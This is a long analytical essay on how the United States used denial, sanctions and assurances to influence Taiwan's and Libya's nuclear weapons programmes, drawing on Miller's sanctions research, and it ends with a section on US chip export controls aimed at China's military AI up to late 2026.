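Taiwan's government started working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in October 1964, when it had a defence treaty with the United States. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017), a dissertation based on declassified American records, counts Taiwan, Japan and South Korea among the allies that went some way towards nuclear weapons despite an American guarantee.

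Taiwan bought a Canadian research reactor, which began running in 1973, and built a small reprocessing laboratory near it. American officials learned of these plans early. In 1973, before any sanctions law existed, they objected when Taiwan tried to buy a larger reprocessing plant from a West German company, and Taiwan dropped the purchase.

In the summer of 1976 international inspectors and American intelligence found more grounds for suspicion. The American ambassador raised the matter with Chiang Ching-kuo, then prime minister, and in September Taiwan promised in a formal note not to do any reprocessing. American experts who visited the following January did not think it was keeping the promise. In the spring of 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory, temporarily shut the reactor and stop any other work that could lead to a bomb, and Taiwan accepted.

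In the 1980s Taiwan secretly restarted its weapons work, and by 1987 it was building a new plutonium separation facility. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA. In January 1988 he left for the United States with his family. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same week, and American officials put their demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan shut the reactor permanently and dismantled the new facility.

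The 1977 result is best described as a suspension, because Taiwan kept the reactor and its scientists and resumed the work when it thought it could do so undetected. In 1988 Taiwan gave up the facilities as well as the plan, which makes that result a convincing reversal.

The United States very probably caused Taiwan's decisions on its nuclear programme in 1977 and 1988. Each decision followed an American demand within weeks and matched it item by item. The programme was not failing for technical reasons. Chiang's death in 1988 may have made compliance easier, since Lee had no personal stake in the project and was not yet secure in office, but Lee is unlikely to have closed it then unless asked. Most of the evidence comes from American documents, so Taiwanese leaders' reasoning is harder to establish than their actions.

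### Why Taiwan yielded

The most obvious difference between Pakistan and Taiwan is how much each depended on American protection. Taiwan faced a much larger enemy that claimed its territory, and only the United States would sell it enough weapons to hold out. After the United States recognised Beijing in 1979 and ended the defence treaty, Taiwan had less protection and needed American goodwill even more. It also relied on American-supplied fuel for its nuclear power stations, which by the mid-1980s produced about half its electricity. American officials told Taiwan plainly that nuclear cooperation was at stake.

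Pakistan had learned to expect little from the United States, which had stopped arms sales during Pakistan's 1965 war with India and had not saved it from defeat in 1971. Pakistan could turn to China for weapons and to Arab governments for money. After 1979 the United States also depended on Pakistan, because it could not supply the Afghan resistance without Pakistan's help.

South Korea's case resembled Taiwan's. According to a review of Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), American threats to withdraw military support probably led South Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It ratified the treaty in April 1975 and gave up a French reprocessing plant in January 1976, both before the Symington amendment.

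The public laws probably had little to do with the two allies' first retreats, because American diplomats had already used private threats to move Taiwan in 1973 and South Korea in 1975. Private pressure let Taiwan back down without admitting that it had ever wanted a bomb, and it let the Americans make precise demands and check that they were met. A public law applies to every country at once and is more useful for warning governments that have not yet started a weapons programme. It can also strengthen a private threat, because a diplomat can say that Congress will leave him no choice. Kissinger said much the same to Bhutto without success, so a private threat backed by a law was not enough on its own.

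The stage of the programme also made a difference, though a limited one. In 1990 the United States was asking Pakistan to give up finished bomb components, while Taiwan never had a bomb. But Pakistan refused in 1977 and 1979, when it was not obviously further ahead than Taiwan. It had no weapons-grade uranium at the time, and its main enrichment plant was unfinished.

Taiwan's programme was also easier to watch than Pakistan's. Inspectors visited Taiwan's reactor, and the CIA had a source near the top of its research institute. Pakistan kept inspectors out of Kahuta. The United States could tell Taiwan exactly what to dismantle and check whether it had done so. Without this knowledge, the demands of 1977 might have produced only a second written promise.

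### Miller's study of sanctions

Two countries are too few to show how often denial works. Miller (2014) studied a larger set of countries in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* and argues that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt nuclear programmes already under way but have deterred other countries from starting them.

He used three kinds of evidence. The first was a statistical analysis of what made countries around the world more or less likely to pursue nuclear weapons from 1950 to 2000. The second was a new list of cases in which the United States had imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons. The third was a detailed study of the decisions of South Korea and Taiwan.

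If American threats deter, countries that depend heavily on the United States should be less likely than others to pursue a bomb, and the difference should appear mainly after Congress made the threats credible. Miller therefore tested statistically how economic and security dependence related to nuclear pursuit before and after the change in policy. In his later book he measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. As he expected, dependent countries have been less likely to pursue nuclear weapons since the late 1970s, and the governments that did pursue them have been "insulated, inward-looking regimes" with little to lose.

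According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller counts 22 cases of sanctions against programmes already running, of which three succeeded. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing the book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), called this "a pretty dismal success rate". The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea from 2002.

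Three in 22 is about 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35% (the usual 95% interval). This range assumes that the cases are independent, which is not quite true because the United States sanctioned some countries more than once.

### A worked example of the selection effect

Miller attributes the low rate to a selection effect. Governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start a programme, and those with the most to lose don't start one. The United States therefore imposes sanctions mainly on governments that have already decided they can tolerate them.

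Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 states want a bomb and all know that the United States will punish any state that tries to build one. Twelve are vulnerable and never start. The other eight start, the United States sanctions all eight, and one stops.

A researcher who studies only the sanctions that the United States imposed will find that they stopped one programme in eight, or 12.5%. Overall, the policy has kept 13 of the 20 states, or 65%, from getting a bomb, including 12 that never started a programme. Counting those 12 changes the assessment of the whole policy, but the success rate against running programmes is still one in eight.

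The figure of 13 in 20 also assumes that all 12 vulnerable states would have started programmes if nobody had threatened them. Perhaps half would have stayed out anyway because a bomb costs too much. In that case, only 14 states would have had programmes without the threat, and the policy stopped seven of those.

| Invented case | Successes | States | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programmes under sanctions | 1 | 8 | 12.5% |
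| All states that want a bomb | 13 | 20 | 65% |
| The same, if six vulnerable states would have stayed out anyway | 7 | 14 | 50% |
| Running programmes, if all 20 states start before the law exists | up to 13 | 20 | up to 65% |

The last row helps to reconcile Miller's finding with the successes in his book *Stopping the Bomb*, which, according to its publisher, explains how the United States can compel countries to reverse ongoing programmes. Suppose that all 20 states, including the 12 vulnerable ones, have started programmes before Congress passes its law. If all 12 stop when they learn of the penalty, along with the one that would have stopped anyway, the success rate is 13 in 20. That is an upper limit, because closing a laboratory is harder than never building one. Once the law is well known, vulnerable states no longer start programmes, and the rate falls to one in eight.

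Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) makes the same point without the arithmetic, concluding that a credible threat can stop a running programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the likelihood of sanctions. His book adds that sanctions can also work if they cost more than the government expected, for example because many other countries join in. Fuhrmann uses the first condition to explain why South Korea and Taiwan gave way, and the second to explain why Iraq did and why Iran did for a time. The list has only three successes, not four, perhaps because a threat was enough for South Korea and the list covers only sanctions that the United States imposed.

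Pakistan's nuclear programme, like Taiwan's, started before the sanctions laws existed, so neither country could have planned for them. Pakistan did not stop, which shows that surprise alone is not enough to end a programme. Taiwan's dependence on the United States must explain much of why it did stop.

Taiwan's second attempt is harder for Miller's argument to explain. After 1977 its leaders can hardly have underestimated the likelihood of American punishment, but they resumed work anyway, probably because they thought they could hide it. They had misjudged their ability to keep the work secret, not American resolve, and the defection exposed the programme in 1988.

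Governments that impose sanctions are selective too. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, studied American sanctions of all kinds since 1945 and modelled the decision to impose them together with their success. The unmeasured factors behind the two had a strong negative correlation, about −0.85, meaning that whatever else pushed the United States to impose sanctions also tended to make them fail. Countries that did more of their trade with the United States were less likely to face sanctions, as Miller's argument would predict. Among sanctioned countries, however, a larger share of trade with the United States did not clearly make success more likely.

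### Objections

Miller's evidence that threats deter new programmes is good, but his reviewers doubt that he can separate the effect of the American laws from everything else that changed in the 1970s. Fuhrmann points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, only a few years before the laws, so comparing the years before and after 1976 may attribute some of the treaty's effect to the laws. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty came into force but before the laws existed. He also found that dependence on the United States still mattered after accounting for whether a country had ratified the treaty.

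Julia Macdonald raises a similar problem about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agreed in the mid-1970s to limit sales of sensitive technology. Miller answers that the export limits applied to everyone, while only countries aligned with the United States stopped starting new programmes. This is a strong reply, but Taiwan's resumption of its programme in the 1980s weakens it.

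Macdonald's other objection, which bears directly on running programmes, is that Miller often judges whether a government believed a threat by whether it complied, although a government may believe a threat and still defy it. She suggests that Taiwan may have taken the early American threats seriously but continued because it feared that the United States would abandon it regardless, or because it expected to keep the work hidden. Miller concedes that he had few internal documents from the governments that faced sanctions.

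Jayita Sarkar doubts that the United States ever had the consistent policy the theory requires. She lists exceptions, including nuclear fuel for India after the 1978 act and the neglect of Pakistan's programme during the Afghan war. Miller accepts the exceptions but thinks American policy still changed greatly after 1964, because before then Washington rarely threatened anyone and even considered helping France. Sarkar is more convincing on Pakistan, because a threat is not very credible to a government that expects to be needed if the sender suspends it whenever it needs the target's help.

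Bell (2023) attributes part of the success of American policy to agreement among politicians at home, which made American commitments believable over long periods. For most of the 1980s, politicians agreed that Afghanistan mattered more than Pakistan's nuclear programme.

Sanctions look less effective in a study that covers only running programmes. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool for the Job*, tracked the enrichment and reprocessing facilities of countries with weapons programmes from 1945 to 2012, and compared each year's policies with what the country did the next year. Countries reduced their facilities after 6.25% of years with nuclear sanctions and 9.13% of years without them. They expanded their facilities after 16.35% of years with sanctions and 14.37% of years without.

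These data show no benefit from sanctions against running programmes and no clear harm. Petrovics reads the figures as a sign that sanctions backfire by making a government feel less safe, but the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The percentages for reductions represent 13 years out of 208 and 61 out of 668, and a gap of this size would often arise by chance. In the regression, which controls for other policies and the period, nuclear sanctions have no significant effect in either direction, and the estimate for reductions changes sign.

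The measure also doesn't reliably show whether a country has given up its weapons programme. Petrovics counts any closure or downgrading of a facility as a reduction, which is a much lower standard than reversal. The measure records one year of reductions each for Taiwan and Pakistan, although Taiwan abandoned the bomb and Pakistan built one.

Civilian nuclear cooperation agreements did better than any other policy in Petrovics's study. Countries reduced their nuclear facilities after 12% of the years in which they had such an agreement, against 5% of the years in which they did not, and this difference remained in the regression. Friendly countries are more likely to get these agreements, so some of the difference may reflect the friendship. But Taiwan's case suggests how an agreement could help, because a country that runs its power stations on American fuel risks losing that fuel if it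 pursues weapons.

Andrew Coe argues that rewards should work under the same conditions as sanctions, since giving up a benefit hurts as much as suffering a penalty. He thinks rewards failed with Pakistan because it expected to get them whether or not it stopped its nuclear programme. Miller thinks a larger reward, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. Nobody offered Pakistan one, and the United States could hardly have done so without alarming India.

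A threat must also come with a believable promise to leave the target alone if it complies. In the commentary for CNAS, Miller argues that the United States has made its threats credible but now has trouble making such promises believable, because it has kept punishing governments that limited their programmes. His examples include Iran, which faced renewed American sanctions in 2018 while complying with a nuclear agreement, and Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and fell eight years later to a rebellion backed by NATO air strikes.

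## Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes in 2003

Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had a promise of this kind when he gave up his weapons programmes. On 19 December 2003 his government announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify this. The United States had imposed sanctions on Libya since the 1970s, and the United Nations imposed its own in 1992, so this was a case of denial followed by a reversal. Officials, many of whom had a policy to defend, began arguing about the cause almost at once.

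### What Libya gave up

Libya's chemical weapons programme was its most advanced, according to the Arms Control Association. A factory at Rabta, completed in 1988, made about 100 tonnes of blister agents and nerve gas in two years. In 2003 Libya still had unfilled bombs and 25 tons of mustard agent, most or all of it more than a decade old.

Libya was much further from a nuclear weapon. After failing to buy a bomb in the 1970s, it tried to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Making enough enriched uranium for a bomb takes many centrifuges, linked in chains called cascades. Libya bought its centrifuges from Pakistan's Abdul Qadeer Khan, who by then ran a smuggling network.

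The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) that Libya had one centrifuge of an older type working by October 2000. Libya then began three cascades, the largest with 64 machines, but had completed none by April 2002. It also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Parts for these arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but without the rotors, the parts that spin. Khan's network had supplied documents on how to design and make a weapon, but the inspectors found no sign that Libya had started work on one, and concluded that it could not have made the components.

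Accounts differ on whether Gaddafi gave up a working nuclear programme. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Libyan officials gave an interviewer two sharply different accounts, and some said there had not been much of a programme. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the negotiations, quotes the scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's view that the project was "better described as a plan than a program", but counters that Libya had spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that its leaders in 2003 believed they were only a few years from a bomb. If they believed that, the programme's weakness does not explain why they gave it up, though it may have made the decision easier.

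An American and British team spent January 2004 listing what Libya had and removing the most important material and equipment. That month Libya joined the treaty banning chemical weapons. It later decided to turn Rabta into a pharmaceuticals plant, which DeSutter, the State Department official responsible for verification, saw as a telling sign that Libya had changed course. Libya also gave nuclear inspectors more access than the law required. The IAEA could not reconstruct every part of the nuclear programme, but it found nothing that contradicted Libya's account. The nuclear programme counts as a reversal on the scale of outcomes.

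### From sanctions to the announcement

The UN sanctions on Libya concerned terrorism, not weapons. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain blamed two Libyan intelligence agents, and the Security Council imposed sanctions when Libya refused to hand the two men over.

The table draws mainly on two accounts. In *Who “Won” Libya?*, the political scientists Jentleson and Whytock follow American policy from the 1980s to 2004. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, Tobey (2017), who had served on George W. Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructs the final nine months from interviews with nine former officials, five of whom had negotiated with the Libyans at length.

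| Date | Sanctions and talks | Libya's weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1993 | The UN imposes sanctions and then tightens them; Washington turns down Libyan approaches | Libya completes a second chemical weapons plant |
| July 1995 | Sanctions continue | Libya decides to step up its nuclear work |
| April 1999 | Libya hands over the two suspects, and the UN suspends its sanctions | Work continues |
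| May to October 1999 | In secret talks Libya offers to end its weapons programmes | Work continues |
| September 2000 | The talks are on hold | Libya receives two advanced centrifuges, then orders thousands more |
| August to September 2002 | A British minister raises the weapons with Gaddafi; Bush and Tony Blair agree to offer normal relations in return for a deal | Large deliveries of centrifuge parts begin in December |
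| March 2003 | Libya approaches British intelligence; the invasion of Iraq begins on 20 March | Libya keeps its orders with Khan |
| August 2003 | Libya agrees to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families, which clears the way for the UN to end its sanctions | |
| September 2003 | Gaddafi tells the CIA that he wants to "clean the file" but objects to inspections | |
| 3 October | Western governments divert the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts, to an Italian port | Libya loses the shipment |
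| 19 to 29 October | American and British experts visit Libya | Libya discloses part of its work |
| 1 to 12 December | The experts return | Libya admits to a nuclear weapons programme and to having weapon designs |
| 13 December | American troops capture Saddam Hussein | |
| 16 to 19 December | Negotiators meet in London, and Blair telephones Gaddafi | Libya makes its announcement |

### Fear of an American attack

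The Bush administration said Libya gave in because it had seen what happened to Iraq, and there is a good case for this. In late 2001 a small American force had quickly removed the Taliban from power in Afghanistan. In May 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, publicly accused Libya of seeking weapons of mass destruction. That December a secret appendix to a new American strategy that allowed pre-emptive attack named Libya as one of its main concerns. Libya's message reached the head of the CIA the day after the invasion of Iraq began. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the American side of the talks, thought the Afghan campaign had deeply impressed the Libyans.

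Vice President Dick Cheney went further and linked the announcement to Saddam's capture, which had come less than a week earlier. The capture cannot have caused the decision, because by 12 December, the day before it, Libya had already admitted to its nuclear programme and shown the experts much of what it had. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said the capture "didn't have anything to do" with Libya's concessions, and his statement is more credible because it did not help his administration's case. Robert Joseph, who negotiated for the White House in London, sensed that the capture weighed heavily on the Libyans. But *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that seeing Saddam pulled from a hole made Gaddafi hesitate, and that it took another telephone call to persuade him.

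The invasion of Iraq is harder to dismiss as a cause. Martin Indyk, in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi’s Hand* (2004), and Leverett, in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004), had both dealt with Libya as officials, and both rejected Bush's explanation. Indyk, who had led the 1999 talks, says that at the first round in May, Libya formally offered to end its weapons programmes. Another participant in those talks, writing in The National Interest (*What Ends Nuclear Weapons Programs*), allows that the invasion might at most have given the later negotiations "a final nudge".

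The 1999 offer shows that Libya was willing to discuss its weapons four years before the invasion of Iraq, but not that it would have given them up. In 2000 it ordered thousands of centrifuges, so Gaddafi may have been insincere, or he may have been acquiring something to trade. The Clinton administration never found out whether he would have disarmed, because it put Lockerbie first and its intelligence agencies saw no urgent threat from Libya's weapons.

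Contacts also resumed before the invasion of Iraq. The journalist Judith Miller reports in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove* that Britain sent emissaries to discuss the weapons in August and the autumn of 2002, while Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam was looking for his own private channel. The invasion can't have started these contacts, but Washington was already threatening Iraq by then, and fear that Libya might be next could have encouraged them.

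Libya's behaviour during 2003 is better evidence that fear does not fully explain the decision. The threat must have looked greatest in April and May, just after Baghdad fell. Yet in those months Libya's negotiators asked for concessions and would not agree to verification, and in September Gaddafi still objected to inspections. He gave way in the autumn, when the American army was tied down in Iraq. Earlier American threats had also produced only limited results. In 1990, fearing an attack on the chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Gaddafi pretended that a fire had destroyed it. He suspended production there but kept the weapons programme.

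### Sanctions and the oil industry

Sanctions are a natural explanation for Libya's decision because the country depended on oil, and American firms had built much of its oil industry. The head of Libya's national oil company complained in 1999 that the Americans knew his equipment and had put every item on the sanctions list. "We've had to go to junkyards to recondition discarded parts," he said. In 1993, UN sanctions also barred other countries from selling Libya certain oil equipment. The economy shrank by 30% that year and grew by less than 1% a year on average from 1992 to 1998. Low oil prices and bad management also hurt the economy.

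The hardship caused political trouble. In 1993 Gaddafi put down an army plot by arresting some 2,000 people, and from 1995 to 1998 fighting with Islamist groups killed about 600. Reformers in his government wanted foreign investment, while other officials wanted to keep defying the West. In 1998 Gaddafi sided with the reformers and declared that "the fashion now is the free market and investments". Jentleson and Whytock call officials like these reformers "transmission belts", because they carry outside pressure to a leader who might otherwise ignore it.

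But sanctions explain the timing poorly. If hardship alone had been enough, Gaddafi should have given in during the 1990s. Instead, in July 1995, with the economy in a terrible state, Libya chose to step up its nuclear work, which fits Miller's finding that sanctions rarely stop a programme already running. By 2003 the pressure had eased, as the UN had suspended its sanctions in 1999 and annual oil revenue had risen from less than $6 billion in 1998 to almost $12 billion.

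American sanctions still mattered in 2003, because Libya needed American technology to revive its ageing oil fields. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* concludes that Gaddafi probably wanted Western contracts and markets more than he wanted the weapons. This is plausible, and if it is right, the sanctions were more useful as something Washington could offer to lift than as a punishment.

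### What the intelligence agencies knew

American and British spies had spent years penetrating Khan's network, and in the autumn of 2003 they learned that the ship BBC China was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The authorities in Taranto removed five large containers of parts, which the ship's papers described as used machinery. On 7 October a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. The first team of experts was in Libya on 19 October.

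Gaddafi had already said in September that "visits" by experts might be acceptable, so the seizure probably hastened the first visit rather than prompting the idea. It had a clearer effect on what Libya would admit. In October the Libyans still held back, above all on nuclear work. When they showed the experts one type of Scud missile, the experts asked where the longer-range ones were. In late November Kappes and his British colleague presented more evidence, and in December the Libyans told them far more. *They Will Laugh at Us* finds that throughout the talks Libya confessed only what the other side already knew.

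Exposure also threatened the supply of parts. Blocked sales had slowed Libya's programme since the 1980s, when American pressure stopped an Argentine sale of plutonium equipment and a Belgian deal for a uranium plant. Khan had given Libya a way round such obstacles. In September 2003 the CIA's director showed Pakistan's president stolen copies of the designs Khan had been selling. Without Khan, Libya would have been left with thousands of incomplete centrifuges and little ability to finish them. It is unknown how clearly Gaddafi understood this in December, but the threat to his supply must have lowered the value of what he was giving up.

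The intelligence is a good explanation of why Libya's disclosure became nearly complete. It doesn't explain why Gaddafi wanted a deal, because Libya had already approached the British in March, seven months before the seizure.

### Relief and a promise to leave Gaddafi in power

For most of the 1980s the United States wanted to remove Gaddafi. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed his family compound and military targets after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub. The threat was credible, but he had no reason to disarm for a government that would still want him gone afterwards. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that this was the main obstacle until the late 1990s, and that the main obstacle from then on was Libya's doubt that it would escape punishment if it gave in.

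Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances that his government would not be overthrown. Before Gaddafi handed over the Lockerbie suspects in 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to him that the trial would not be used to undermine his government. In October 2003 Gaddafi asked the CIA officer Stephen Kappes whether he could trust Bush, and Kappes said he could if he disarmed. Late in the talks Gaddafi insisted that Washington drop the goal of overthrowing him. On 18 December Blair promised him by telephone that London and Washington would respond well to a clear statement that Libya was giving up its weapons programmes.

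By 2003 Gaddafi had some evidence that such promises would be kept. In 1998 the United States and Britain had tied the UN sanctions to Lockerbie and left the American ones tied to weapons. Libya could therefore settle one dispute at a time and see whether sanctions were eased in return. It handed over the suspects, and the UN suspended its sanctions. According to Leverett, American negotiators consistently said that settling Lockerbie would not end the American sanctions unless Libya also dealt with its weapons. They did not demand democracy as well, although Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reportedly wanted to add it to the agenda. Bolton pushed for a larger role in the talks, but the British persuaded the White House to keep him out.

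Kappes told the Libyans in April 2003 that they would get nothing until the United States could verify that the programmes were gone. Relief came quickly after the announcement. Washington lifted its travel ban in February 2004, began easing trade sanctions in April and ended most of the rest in September.

The assurance explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure how much Gaddafi trusted anyone. The book chapter rates the credibility of American assurances as "lower" in March 2003 and "high" in December, but this may infer his trust from the fact that he complied. Libya also made its approach in March, so a lack of assurance did not stop it from opening talks. Still, Gaddafi repeatedly asked for assurances before he agreed to disarm, and this evidence does not depend on the outcome. Jentleson and Whytock call the reassurances "absolutely crucial".

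Most of these causes were probably necessary, and none was enough on its own. Without the sanctions, the United States would have had little to offer that Gaddafi wanted. Without the promise to leave him in power, he would have expected disarming to bring him down. If the intelligence had been poor, he would probably have tried to get away with a partial confession, as he tried to do in October. The Iraq war is the least clearly necessary, because Libya had offered to talk about its weapons long before. Jentleson and Whytock think American force was a factor but probably not the most important one. It may have brought the deal forward, but it also gave Gaddafi fresh reason to doubt American promises to leave him alone.

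### Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011

In early 2011 Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising, and on 17 March the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians. An American-led coalition started bombing two days later. NATO's air campaign lasted seven months and helped the rebels overthrow and kill Gaddafi.

Defenders of the intervention can argue that it broke no promise, because the assurances of 2003 concerned Gaddafi's weapons and he had since given other countries a new reason to act. The assurances were also informal, and both Bush and Blair had left office. But these distinctions would do little to reassure another government that was considering a similar deal and worried about its own survival. Keeping the programme might not have saved Gaddafi, however, since Libya had no working centrifuge cascade in 2003 and its supplier was about to be shut down.

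Common Dreams' *Libya Intervention More Questionable in Rear View Mirror* (2013) reports that North Korea felt Gaddafi's fate had vindicated its decision to build nuclear weapons. It also reports that hard-liners in Iran cited Libya as an argument against any nuclear concessions before talks in Kazakhstan in April 2013. These are a journalist's summaries, and North Korea and the Iranian hard-liners each had their own reasons to say such things. North Korea already had nuclear weapons by 2005, so Gaddafi's fate cannot have caused it to build them and could only have made it less likely to give them up.

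Iran's hard-liners did not win the argument straight away. In 2015 the government accepted strict limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. Unlike Libya, it kept centrifuges and the right to run them, so it could expand the work again if the other side broke its word. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

In a commentary for CNAS, Miller suggests how to make such promises more believable. He wants presidents to consult Congress more closely, so that a later government is less likely to undo a deal, and he wants sanctions relief to arrive promptly, with export credits if necessary. These measures might help a government that fears losing its trade, but they would do much less for a ruler who fears being overthrown and killed, as Gaddafi was.

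## American controls on advanced chips and China's military AI

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back China's armed forces by denying the whole country the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Training a large AI model takes thousands of these chips, running together for weeks. China's military was already buying AI systems when the controls began, so the controls, like the sanctions on Pakistan, were aimed at a running programme. But unlike a nuclear centrifuge, which has few civilian customers, an advanced chip can be used to train a shopping assistant as well as to help design a missile.

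China has not given up military AI, and nobody in Washington seems to have expected it to. People disagree about whether the controls have slowed China down or helped it build a chip industry that later embargoes cannot harm, though both could be true.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, announced the controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to sell China the chips used for advanced AI, computers containing those chips, or parts for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to equip factories in China that made more advanced chips. These were logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or less, working memory at 18 nanometres or less, and flash storage with 128 layers or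 more. Smaller nanometre figures mean finer circuits. American people and companies also needed permission to help these factories.

The rule also covered some chips made abroad with American technology. This mattered because Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan. The Bureau would normally refuse to license sales of the chips to China, or sales of equipment to Chinese-owned factories. It would consider equipment sales to foreign-owned factories case by case.

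In its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau said that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, and design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also mentioned the surveillance of Chinese citizens. It restricted sales to everyone in China because "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of moving technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, made it hard to tell who the final user would be. The declared aim was to limit what China could obtain and develop, which is less than reversing its weapons programmes.

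### Revisions up to December 2026

The US government has repeatedly changed the rules, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. The table draws mainly on a Reuters explainer, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Covered chips that Nvidia and others had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits | Tighter |
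| December 2024 | Restricted more chip-making equipment and the fast memory that AI chips use | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Announced a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration declined to enforce | None |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again and lifted limits on chip-design software | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200, subject to licences | Looser |
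| November 2026 | Restricted rented computing and required licences for five more countries | Tighter |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration banned its sale there but lifted the ban within three months, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025). The administration also dropped limits on chip-design software as part of a deal in which China eased its own controls on minerals, according to Electronics360, an engineering news site. Pakistan had already learned that Washington would suspend a penalty when it needed something in return, and China had reason to conclude the same.

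Under the H200 rule, sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States and were subject to a 25% tariff on the way, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By May 2026 the Bureau had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, including 272,000 for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent was already on the Pentagon's list of companies that it accuses of aiding China's military, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. The Pentagon added the other three in June, after the approvals.

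Few of these chips arrived at first. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was now the main obstacle, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August it let in a limited number but required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

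In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H200. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the waiting chips as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

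On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, so the halt seems to cover it too. As of early December, American policy still allows H200 sales to China under licence, but Nvidia is not selling any there.

Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not legally buy. The Bureau's earlier guidance had said that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the number of bits in each operation. An H200 chip rates about 15,800,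 so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), five countries now need licences: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### What China was doing before October 2022

China's leaders had decided to make their own advanced chips, and to use AI in war, years before the American announcement. In 2014 the government set up a national fund of about 139 billion yuan to invest in chip companies, and in 2019 it added a second of about 204 billion. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. In 2017 the government said China would lead the world in AI by 2030. Its 2019 defence white paper described a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI.

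Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that Chinese military units and state defence companies had awarded in 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips that the researchers could identify in the military's purchase records from that year. Because the programme was using American technology, cutting off the supply had a real chance of hurting it.

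Chinese factories were also more advanced than many people in Washington assumed. In July 2022 the research firm TechInsights reported that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was producing a 7-nanometre chip. SMIC had reached that level before the controls existed, so the 7-nanometre chip in a 2023 Huawei phone does not prove that the controls spurred China on, though people often say it does.

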